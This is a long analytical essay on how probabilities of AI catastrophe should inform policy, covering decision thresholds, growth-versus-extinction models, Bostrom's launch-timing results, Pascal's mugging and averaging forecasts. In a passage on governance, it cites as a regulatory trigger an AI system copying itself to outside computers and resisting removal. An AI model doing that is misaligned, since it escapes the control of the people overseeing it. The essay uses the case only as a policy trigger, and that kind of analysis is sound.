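To decide whether to buy their precaution, Anna and Ben needed the probability of a catastrophe, the loss it would cause and the cost of the precaution. They didn't have to say whether they believed a catastrophe was coming. But in arguments about AI, someone may say "I don't believe AI will kill us all" and think this settles what governments should do.

### Credence, belief and action

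A homeowner who thinks her house has a one in 1,000 chance of burning down this year doesn't believe it will burn down. She may still pay $600 to insure it for $400,000, even though her expected loss is $400. This makes sense if losing the house would hurt her more than 1,000 times as much as losing $600. Similarly, a driver who is 99% sure a bridge will hold believes it will, and should still take another road.

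Someone who says they don't believe AI will cause a catastrophe might put the probability at 0.001% or at 40%. These probabilities could justify very different policies, so the statement alone doesn't support any of them.

According to the Lockean thesis, named after the philosopher John Locke, to believe a claim is to have a credence in it above some cut-off, such as 99%. This conflicts with the principle that if you believe A and you believe B, you should believe "A and B". In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so you should believe of each ticket that it will lose. By the principle, you should then believe that every ticket will lose, although you know that one will win. Raising the cut-off doesn't help, because a larger lottery produces the same contradiction for any cut-off below 100%.

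Some philosophers respond that it can be rational to believe each of several claims without believing that all of them are true, and others that belief requires more than a high credence. Neither response changes what a ticket is worth. If the prize is $10,000, each ticket is worth about $10, so an owner shouldn't throw hers away even if she believes it will lose.

A person can disbelieve every story they have heard about AI catastrophe and still have good reason to prepare for a catastrophe. Suppose they have heard 20 stories, at most one of which can come true, and give each a probability of 2%. If they disbelieve any story they are at least 90% sure is false, they disbelieve all 20, because they are 98% sure that each one is false. But the probability that one of the 20 will come true is 20 times 2%, or 40%.

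### The decision threshold

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L and has probability p if nobody acts. An action that costs C would remove a fraction r of that probability. The expected loss is pL without the action and (1 − r)pL with it, so the action saves rpL on average. It is worth taking if rpL is greater than C, or in other words if:

p > C ÷ (rL)

For example, valuing the loss at $1 million for each of the roughly 8 billion people now alive makes L $8,000 trillion. If a safety programme costs $400 billion and removes 10% of the risk, the threshold is 0.4 ÷ (0.1 × 8,000), or 0.05%. The programme saves an expected $8 trillion, 20 times its cost, if p is 1%, and an expected $80 billion, a fifth of its cost, if p is 0.01%.

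The gap between 1% and 0.01% therefore matters here, but other assumptions matter as much. Each row of the table changes one of them. All the figures are illustrative.

| Assumption | Threshold | At p = 1% | At p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.05% | Act | Don't act |
| The programme costs only $4 billion | 0.0005% | Act | Act |
| It removes only 0.1% of the risk | 5% | Don't act | Don't act |
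| Side effects add 0.01 percentage points to the risk | 0.15% | Act | Don't act |
| It also delays $10 trillion of benefits from AI | 1.3% | Don't act | Don't act |

People who agree on p can still disagree about the programme because they disagree about r. If a measure is cheap, two people can both support it even when their estimates of p differ a hundredfold. Counting future generations in L would lower every threshold, perhaps enormously, which is why some arguments about AI resemble Pascal's wager.

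Side effects are a serious problem for the most ambitious proposals. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists 14 ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later.

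A reader who commented on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that a government can't learn from a p(doom) what any intervention would achieve. Analysts can compare a climate policy with a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but there is no such baseline for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable anyway in order to sell them. The commenter goes too far in concluding that probabilities are therefore useless for AI risk, but a government does need two of them, one if it adopts the policy and one if it doesn't. The difference between them is the quantity rp in the formula. A published p(doom) may match neither, because it usually averages over whatever the forecaster expects governments to do.

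### Economic growth against extinction

Economists have used the probability of catastrophe to ask whether humanity should build advanced AI at all. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagines a planner who must choose when to stop running an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

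A simplified version shows why. Let C be consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive, and u(C) the welfare it gives them each year, with death counting as zero. Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by a fraction g for as long as humanity lasts, but it also risks all future welfare with probability d. The planner should stop when the two balance:

g × C × u′(C) = d × u(C)

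Here u′(C) is the extra welfare from one more unit of consumption. Suppose growth is 10% a year, the yearly risk is 1%, and people start at 20 times subsistence. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should stop when consumption reaches about 22,000 times subsistence. Getting there takes 70 years and carries a 50% chance of extinction. If welfare is instead 1 − 1/C, which stays below 1, the planner should stop at 11 times subsistence. People are already richer than that, so the planner should never switch the AI on.

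Growiec and Prettner extend this work in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their main comparison, consumption grows by 1.75% a year if humans stay in charge. If AI takes over and shares human goals, it grows by 30% a year. If AI takes over and doesn't share them, everyone dies at once. The planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. The highest acceptable probability of extinction, p, is the one at which the gamble is exactly as good as staying in charge:

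(1 − p) × welfare with a successful AI takeover = welfare without a takeover

Their measure of risk aversion, θ, determines how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Welfare is logarithmic in consumption when θ = 1 and has an upper bound when θ is above 1. The last column of the table repeats their calculation with a different subsistence level.

| θ | Highest acceptable risk, as published | If subsistence costs $1,000 a year |
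|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which is in line with most estimates of how people treat risks to their income, and so arrive at 0.28%. They warn that nobody knows whether such estimates apply to the extinction of humanity.

The starting point of the published figures is also a problem. The figures fit a world in which people already consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive. This looks like yearly consumption in dollars, with subsistence set at one dollar a year. When θ is above 1, people that far above subsistence have almost nothing left to gain from growth, so they should accept hardly any risk. If subsistence is $1,000 a year and everything else stays the same, the acceptable risk at θ = 1.5 is about 9%. The conclusion that AI must be almost completely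 safe therefore depends on the subsistence level as well as on risk aversion.

Growiec and Prettner also ask what society would pay to remove the danger, a question Jones took up in 2025. Even with θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. However, the 87.5% figure is what the planner would pay to remove the risk completely, and no available measure would do that. If extra research would remove only a thousandth of the risk, it would be worth far less. Their calculation contains no estimate of how much risk a given amount of spending would remove.

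### Longer lives

Advanced AI might also make people live longer, and extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption does. When Jones allowed for AI that reduces mortality, the risk worth taking was much higher. Almost all of Bostrom's analysis depends on this possibility, which is why he compares superintelligence to risky surgery.

He counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everybody's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, instead of never, then increases their life expectancy if:

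(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any p below 97.1%. The limit is that high mostly because of Bostrom's assumption about medicine. If success would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33.3%. Keeping the 1,400-year lifespan but discounting future years by 3% a year lowers the limit from 97.1% to about 44%.

Humanity can also launch later, after making AI safer. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But people alive today have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and they would miss the long life they would have had in the 80% of cases where the launch would have succeeded. Their expected loss is 2%, or about 1.9% after subtracting the value of the year they live while waiting. The gain is slightly larger than the loss, so waiting a year is better than launching immediately. The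 best time to launch is after about eight months, when the risk has fallen to 18.6%.

These are some of the other results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without discounting:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
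| 50% | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Very slow safety progress often favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, while very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. The old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, since they are less likely to survive the wait.

The main objection to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it leaves out everyone who might live in the future. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be his says he wouldn't call the paper's moral stance correct or endorse it all things considered.

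The choice of stance makes a large difference. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching AI against the other existential risks humanity faces while waiting. This comparison doesn't count individual deaths from old age as a reason to launch sooner. If those other risks came to 0.5% a year, and research again cut a 20% risk from AI by a tenth each year, humanity should wait 14 years instead of eight months, until the risk from AI was about 4.5%. Binder was still surprised at how easily it could be rational to take a risk of a few percent. Binder also worries that people who care mainly about their own survival would accept higher risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always make humanity safer.

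If someone puts the risk from AI at 5% and expects research to cut it by a tenth each year, Bostrom's analysis implies that they should launch it now, whereas Growiec and Prettner's published baseline implies that they should not build it. The two analyses differ on what AI would give people and how much people should value it, so better forecasting wouldn't settle the question.

### Waiting for information

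As Anna and Ben's experiment showed, waiting for information is useful only if the information could change the decision. Suppose a government puts p at 0.1%, above the 0.05% threshold for the $400 billion programme. Starting the programme now would save an expected $800 billion, for a net gain of $400 billion.

A three-year study is equally likely to raise the government's estimate to 0.19% or lower it to 0.01%. If the government waits, it will start the programme only if the estimate rises, in which case the net gain would be $1.12 trillion. That result has a 50% chance, so waiting is worth $560 billion on average, $160 billion more than starting now. The benefit of waiting comes entirely from avoiding the programme if the study shows it would be a waste.

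But the programme may be less effective if it starts late, because companies will have built more systems and become more committed to their methods. Suppose after three years it can remove only 7% of the risk instead of 10%. Waiting is then worth $332 billion, which is less than starting now, even though the study is just as informative. In this example, the government should wait only if a late programme would keep at least 79% of its effect.

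The best time to wait also depends on when researchers can learn most. Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once an AI capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% or less after that. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and ends just as progress slows down. He therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists and pausing before deploying it widely. This assumes that developers can safely keep and study the system during the pause, and that competitors won't force them to end it early.

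*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also models tests of how dangerous the system is. The planner starts by treating seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time, so one pass proves little, but repeated failures are a strong warning. The planner launches early after a run of passes and waits longer after failures. In one of the paper's eight scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight, but only because the planner acts on the results, so a company that would launch whatever the tests showed would gain nothing from them.

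### What governments owe the public

A democratic government has to explain its decisions to the people it governs, whereas a planner in an economic model can act on any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A minister who restricts AI because of a forecast must be able to explain the forecast to the public, which is possible only if the forecaster has explained it first.

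This matters most when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls much more on some people than on others. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a restriction on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. The government would be asking the many people and companies who would benefit from these models to give up that benefit because of a speculative danger. By contrast, a company that uses a poor forecast for its own plans doesn't force anyone else to accept it.

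The size of the possible loss makes the problem worse. If billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk could justify spending far more on prevention, or stopping AI development. In the example above, the expected loss is $80 trillion at 1% and $0.8 trillion at 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify choosing one of these probabilities over the other, so they don't want a drastic policy to depend on the choice.

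They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. The threshold formula shows what this means. If a policy also has ordinary benefits worth B, it is worth adopting when:

p > (C − B) ÷ (rL)

If B is greater than C, the policy is worth adopting whatever p is. Suppose better security at AI companies costs $10 billion and prevents $12 billion of ordinary theft and fraud. A government could defend the spending even to someone who thinks the risk of extinction is zero.

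One reader replied that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. The security measures might be helpful on balance and still be far too weak. If p is 10% and they remove only a hundredth of the risk, a government that adopts only measures everyone can accept leaves a 9.9% probability of catastrophe.

Defenders of stronger action can also repeat Carlsmith's point that a government is making a bet about the risk even when it turns down a precaution. Bostrom similarly argues against treating a halt to AI as the safe option, because about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths.

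This reply shows that a government can't avoid judging the risk by leaving things as they are. But Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that their argument is about coercion. A government may need a better reason to forbid something than to allow it.

That answer is reasonable for restrictions that protect people only from their own choices. It is weaker here because a company that builds a dangerous AI puts billions of people at risk without their consent. Those people can also ask their government for a justification, and "nobody can estimate the danger" is a poor justification for letting the company continue. So the principle that reasonable people must be able to accept a policy doesn't automatically favour leaving AI unrestricted.

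Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to respond faster to new evidence, so a compromise may be possible. A legislature could decide in advance which observable events would trigger stricter rules, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers and resisting removal. Citizens could examine the trigger and check whether it had occurred without agreeing on a p(doom). The legislature would still have to judge how strict the rules should be and whether the trigger would occur early enough for the rules to work.

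## Very small probabilities of very large losses

The larger the possible loss, the lower the probability of catastrophe that justifies a precaution. For the $400 billion safety programme, the threshold was 0.05% when we counted only people now alive. If we also count 10 quadrillion people who might live later, again valuing each life at $1 million, the threshold falls to one in 2.5 billion.

Someone who weighs losses by their probability, never gives a possibility a probability of 0, and sets no limit on how large a loss can be can justify any sacrifice by supposing a large enough loss. Even the least likely claim they have ever heard could then determine everything they do.

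### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they think God probably doesn't exist. Believers give up only finite goods, heaven is infinitely good, and any probability above 0 multiplied by infinity is infinite. The usual objection is that there might be a god who rewards doubters and damns believers. Belief and doubt would then both carry a chance of infinite gain and a chance of infinite loss, so the calculation can't show which is better.

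The same problem arises without infinity. In Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger threatens to kill an enormous but finite number of people unless you pay him. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal: in return for his wallet, the mugger will use magic to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal values the money in the wallet at one happy day, and considers 2,000 happy days exactly twice as good as 1,000. He puts the probability that the mugger has such powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal's expected gain is:

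1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal sees no flaw in the mugger's argument and hands over his wallet. He would have done the same had he given a smaller probability, because the mugger asked for the probability before naming the reward and could have offered more.

### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of refusing the mugger has an unpleasant consequence. They imagine that you are about to die and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. He then offers 100 years at a slightly lower probability, and continues in the same way.

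| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than one in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies the reward by ten and barely raises the risk, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

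The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with any reward that you would get for certain.
2. Suppose that a large enough increase in the reward can always make up for a slightly lower probability. Then there is always another trade worth accepting.
3. A finite number of slight reductions can bring the probability down to any level above 0. At 0.1% per trade, it takes about 27,600 trades to reach one in a trillion.
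4. If each ticket is better than the one before, the last ticket is better than the first. So you should give up the certain reward for a one in a trillion chance of a bigger one.

Beckstead and Thomas call people who accept this conclusion reckless. They call those who reject the second step timid, because at some point these people refuse to accept even a slightly lower probability, however much bigger the reward. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives the example of a person who runs out of toilet paper because they won't risk being hit by a car on the way to the shops.

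The only other option is to reject the fourth step by denying that "better than" is transitive. Someone who does this can prefer every ticket to the one before and still prefer the first ticket to the last. The devil could then charge them a small fee to swap the last ticket for the first, and repeat the whole series of trades.

The same choice arises for losses. A person who is reckless about losses would rather let a million people die for certain than accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vastly larger number of deaths.

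### Limits on value

Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that utility has an upper limit. Suppose Pascal thinks that extra happy days, however many, can't be worth more than a trillion times the value of one. If the chance that the mugger keeps his promise is one in 10 quadrillion, his best possible offer is worth a ten-thousandth of a happy day, so Pascal keeps his wallet.

This is a form of timidity, and Beckstead and Thomas find that it leads to odd choices even when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose 10 billion extra years of happy life would bring you very close to the limit. A fair coin will give you those years if it lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Someone offers to raise the prize for heads to 10⁸⁰ years if you accept one more second of misery for tails. On this view you should refuse, because the years beyond the first 10 billion add almost no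 value.

If the limit applies to the value of the whole world, other people's lives matter less when the world is already going well. You might then need to know how many wonderful lives there once were in distant galaxies to say how much it matters to help people in poverty today. Wilkinson (2022) raises a similar objection in *In defense of fanaticism*, using the example of ancient Egypt, whose people our choices can't affect.

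A limit doesn't rule out all long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that life was always good there. If they are right, the world is already close to the limit, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. So it could be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the histories are false.

A limit on how bad an outcome can be is even harder to defend than a limit on how good one can be. It implies that, once enough people are suffering, it hardly matters whether many more suffer too.

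### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that very small probabilities should count as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this rule. Monton's own cut-off is about one in 2 quadrillion, so he could ignore Bostrom's mugger.

Whether a probability falls below a cut-off depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and ignores any probability below one in a billion. About 2.3 billion seconds remain until 2100, so the probability that the catastrophe begins in a particular second averages about one in 230 billion. By considering each second separately, this person could ignore the whole 1%.

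Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a small total probability, except to break ties. The repaired rule gives strange results near the cut-off. A chance just below the cut-off of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one, even if the two chances differ by a trillionth of a percent. The mugger can also still succeed by promising enough if the probability of the promised outcome is just above the cut-off.

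People who each ignore a small risk can also create a large one together. Suppose a million laboratories are each considering an experiment with a one in 2 million chance of starting a deadly pandemic. If they all ignore probabilities below one in a million and go ahead, the chance of at least one pandemic is 39%.

Smith's rule may not even prevent recklessness. Wilkinson notes that in the version Smith prefers, whenever a gamble has a finite number of possible outcomes, the cut-off is lower than the probability of the least likely one, so the rule ignores none of them.

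### Doubting large promises

Most people would say the mugger becomes less believable as he promises more. Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way at first, giving the mugger a one in 1,000 chance of returning with ten times the money and a much lower chance of returning with 2,000 times as much. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that the mugger never objects to this reasoning. If the probability falls faster than the promise grows, a bigger promise has a lower expected value.

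The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason why the probability should fall as the mugger's number grows. If some people each control the fate of N others, and no two of them control the same people, at most about one person in N can have such control. So before seeing any evidence, you should give yourself at most about a one in N chance of being one of them. The expected number of people whose fate you control is then at most about one, whatever number the mugger names.

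Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reached a similar result by treating claims of enormous benefits as very noisy measurements. Suppose most actions do between −1 and 1 units of good, following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that an action will do X units, with a typical error that is also X. By Bayes' theorem, the expected good is X ÷ (X² + 1), which is 0.5 if X is 1, about 0.1 if X is 10, and about 0.001 if X is 1,000.

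These answers can make people unable to learn from evidence, though they are the most natural ones to give an actual mugger. Yudkowsky objected that under Hanson's rule, a claim about 10¹⁰⁰ people would remain incredible even if the mugger tore open the sky to prove his powers. The chance that you are hallucinating is far greater than one in 10¹⁰⁰, so nothing you could see would be strong enough evidence. Karnofsky's result also depends on the bell curve, which gives extremely good actions almost no probability before any evidence comes in. Hanson's argument doesn't cover Bostrom's story, where all the happy days go to Pascal himself.

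Doubting that a promise will be kept doesn't answer Beckstead and Thomas's argument either, because the devil's probabilities are stipulated in the example. Someone who accepts those probabilities still has to be timid, reckless or non-transitive.

### Accepting the conclusion

Wilkinson accepts that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better than a guaranteed smaller one, a view he calls fanaticism. In his main example, you have $2,000 to give away. One charity will use it to prevent one death from malaria. The other will use it to study how to run computers on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, and this research has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. A fanatic would fund the research even if that chance were one in 10¹⁰⁰.

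He admits this sounds absurd, but doesn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. He also thinks the alternatives are worse, partly because of the argument about ancient Egypt. He defends that argument against later critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

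Fanaticism has its own problems, however. Consider a gamble with a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every payout is finite. Suppose there are two independent tickets for this gamble. Neither is better before they are played, but once the first is played, you would rather have the second, whatever the first paid. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless people face a similar puzzle even if they don't calculate expected values.

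Recklessness also leads to Pascal's wager. If a tiny chance of a huge finite reward is better than a certain benefit, the same chance of an infinite reward must be better too. A reckless person would therefore give up every finite good for any chance of heaven.

People who are unsure which view is right can't easily compromise between the views. If they average them by expected utility, any credence in a reckless view, however small, makes them reckless.

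I would not expect this dispute to be settled soon, and fortunately most decisions about AI don't depend on it.

### Whether concern about AI is a Pascal's mugging

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some people see extinction as almost unimaginably bad because it would prevent every future life, including simulated ones. On this view, preventing extinction would always be everyone's top priority, however small the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager and say it has "a powerful hold" on people who work on AI safety.

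The usual reply is that the published estimates aren't tiny. A 1% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, not counting future generations. The table applies this reasoning to the $400 billion programme, which cuts the risk by a tenth.

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths among people now alive | Programme's expected benefit, present people only | Expected benefit with 10 quadrillion future people |
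|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | $8 trillion | $10 million trillion |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | $80 billion | $100,000 trillion |
| One in 5 million | 1,600 | $160 million | $200 trillion |
| One in a trillion | 0.008 | $800 | $1 billion |

At a probability of 1%, the benefits to people now alive are enough to justify the programme's cost, so the comparison with Pascal fails. At 0.01%, the programme is worth its cost only if future people are counted too. But people insure their homes against risks of that size, so 0.01% isn't a Pascalian probability, and a programme costing less than $80 billion would still be worthwhile for present people alone.

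Narayanan and Kapoor's charge is much stronger at a probability of one in 5 million, because the programme would then cost 2,500 times what it is worth to people now alive, and its supporters would have to justify it by counting enormous numbers of future people. At one in a trillion, even 10 quadrillion future people wouldn't justify the cost, but anyone could reverse that result by assuming a larger future population, without learning anything about AI.

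If an estimate of 1% is unreliable, it may be a bad basis for policy. That objection is separate from Pascal's mugging, which doesn't describe a person who really believes the risk is 1%.

The charge applies more strongly to an individual's actions, because what matters is how much they change the risk. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. If the effect is proportional to the money, a $2,000 donation has a one in 50 billion chance, which saves 0.16 lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. Wilkinson cites a 2019 GiveWell estimate that distributing bednets prevents a young child's death for about $3,710, so the same $2,000 would prevent about 0.54 deaths.

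On these figures, a donor who cares only about people now alive should buy bednets. Counting 10 quadrillion future people raises the value of the AI donation to 200,000 expected lives, but that value depends on a one in 50 billion chance that the donation makes any difference. If $1 billion had a one in 1,000 chance of averting catastrophe instead, the AI donation would save 16 present lives in expectation, and the case for it wouldn't depend on counting future people.

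EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such causes to voting. One vote may have only a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election. But if the better candidate would make 300 million people $1,000 better off, that vote is worth an expected $30,000, and few people would call this a mugging. The comparison works when many people together have a substantial effect. If 10,000 researchers would jointly lower the risk by one percentage point, each lowers it by an average of one in a million, which saves 8,000 expected lives. If they all ignored chances that small, they would all stop. Petra Kosonen likewise thinks that people can discount small probabilities and still give priority to the far future, according to a *Summary* of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*.

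But the comparison with voting can't justify acting on every tiny probability. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub uses research on existential risk to argue that Pascal should buy him a pint, since any everyday act has some tiny chance of affecting humanity's future. Buying pints has no known effect on extinction, even when many people do it. With chances this small, we also can't tell whether an act helps or harms. If a pint is 50.1% likely to lower the risk and 49.9% likely to raise it by the same amount, its expected benefit is only 0.2% of what it would be if the pint were certain to lower the risk.

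### Why high estimates dominate an average

Tiny probabilities can also cause problems within a single person's estimate. In *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, titotal (2024) imagines a journalist who asks a cosmologist for the probability that our universe is a simulation that its makers will switch off. The cosmologist has no idea, but when pressed, he gives a 1% chance that the true probability is between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, a 1% chance that it is between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on up to a 1% chance that it is between 10% and 100%.

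The cosmologist's median estimate is 10⁻⁵⁰. But the journalist takes the mean, 0.43%, and reports that a renowned cosmologist sees a one-in-230 chance of doom. About 90% of that mean comes from the top slice of the cosmologist's range, to which he gave only 1% probability.

titotal applies the same method to AI. Harriet gives 5% to a theory on which catastrophe is nearly certain, 70% to one on which it has a 1% chance, and 25% to one on which it has a one in a trillion chance. Her overall probability is:

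5% × 100% + 70% × 1% + 25% × (almost 0) = 5.7%

The theory she considers least likely supplies 88% of the total. Her median is 1%.

titotal doubts that people should act on such means. Suppose the cosmologist could press a button that would certainly prevent a shutdown but had a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. By the mean, he should press it, since this cuts the risk from one in 230 to one in 1,000. titotal would refuse. He worries that the method rewards claims nobody can disprove, so that ghosts might come out as a bigger danger than asteroids.

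However, the rules of probability require the mean, and the median has the worse defect of depending on how a person divides up their beliefs, as one commenter on titotal's post observed. If Harriet merges her first two theories into one called "AI could be dangerous", the merged theory has a 75% probability and implies a 7.6% risk. Her median rises from 1% to 7.6% while her mean stays at 5.7%, though she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

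The mistake is in the cosmologist's distribution. He chose 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as the lowest value only because it seemed ridiculously small. If he had stopped at 10⁻¹⁰, his mean would have been 4.3%, and if he had gone down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it would have been 0.04%. If someone knew nothing, their answer wouldn't depend on this choice. Another commenter suspected that the cosmologist never believed there was a 1% chance of living in a universe with at least a 10% risk of being switched off. If he wouldn't press the button, this disbelief is probably the reason.

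So anyone whose mean is high but whose median is low should check most carefully how much weight they give their most alarming theory. If Harriet gives hers 1% instead of 5%, and moves the other 4 percentage points to her second theory, her overall probability falls from 5.7% to 1.7%. Changing the one in a trillion to one in a billion would make no visible difference.

Comparing many risks creates a further bias. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies the optimizer's curse, which is that the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Suppose ten dangers each have a true probability of 0.1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a 99.9% chance that the highest estimate will be 1%. People comparing risks should therefore lower the top estimates before using them, especially the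 most uncertain ones.

Harriet should use her mean for decisions based on expected value. But if she publishes only "5.7%", readers may think she sees a moderate danger in every plausible future. She would tell them more by saying that she gives a 5% chance to a theory on which disaster is almost certain, and about a 1% chance to disaster if that theory is wrong. A government that knew this might first fund research into whether the theory is true.

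A survey's mean needs more caution, because whether to adopt it also depends on how much weight each respondent deserves. If 95 experts put a risk at 0.1% and five put it at 90%, the mean is 4.6% and the median is 0.1%. A reader who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should adopt 4.6%, while one with good reason to think the five are mistaken should stay near 0.1%. The median alone would not show either reader that five experts gave much higher estimates.
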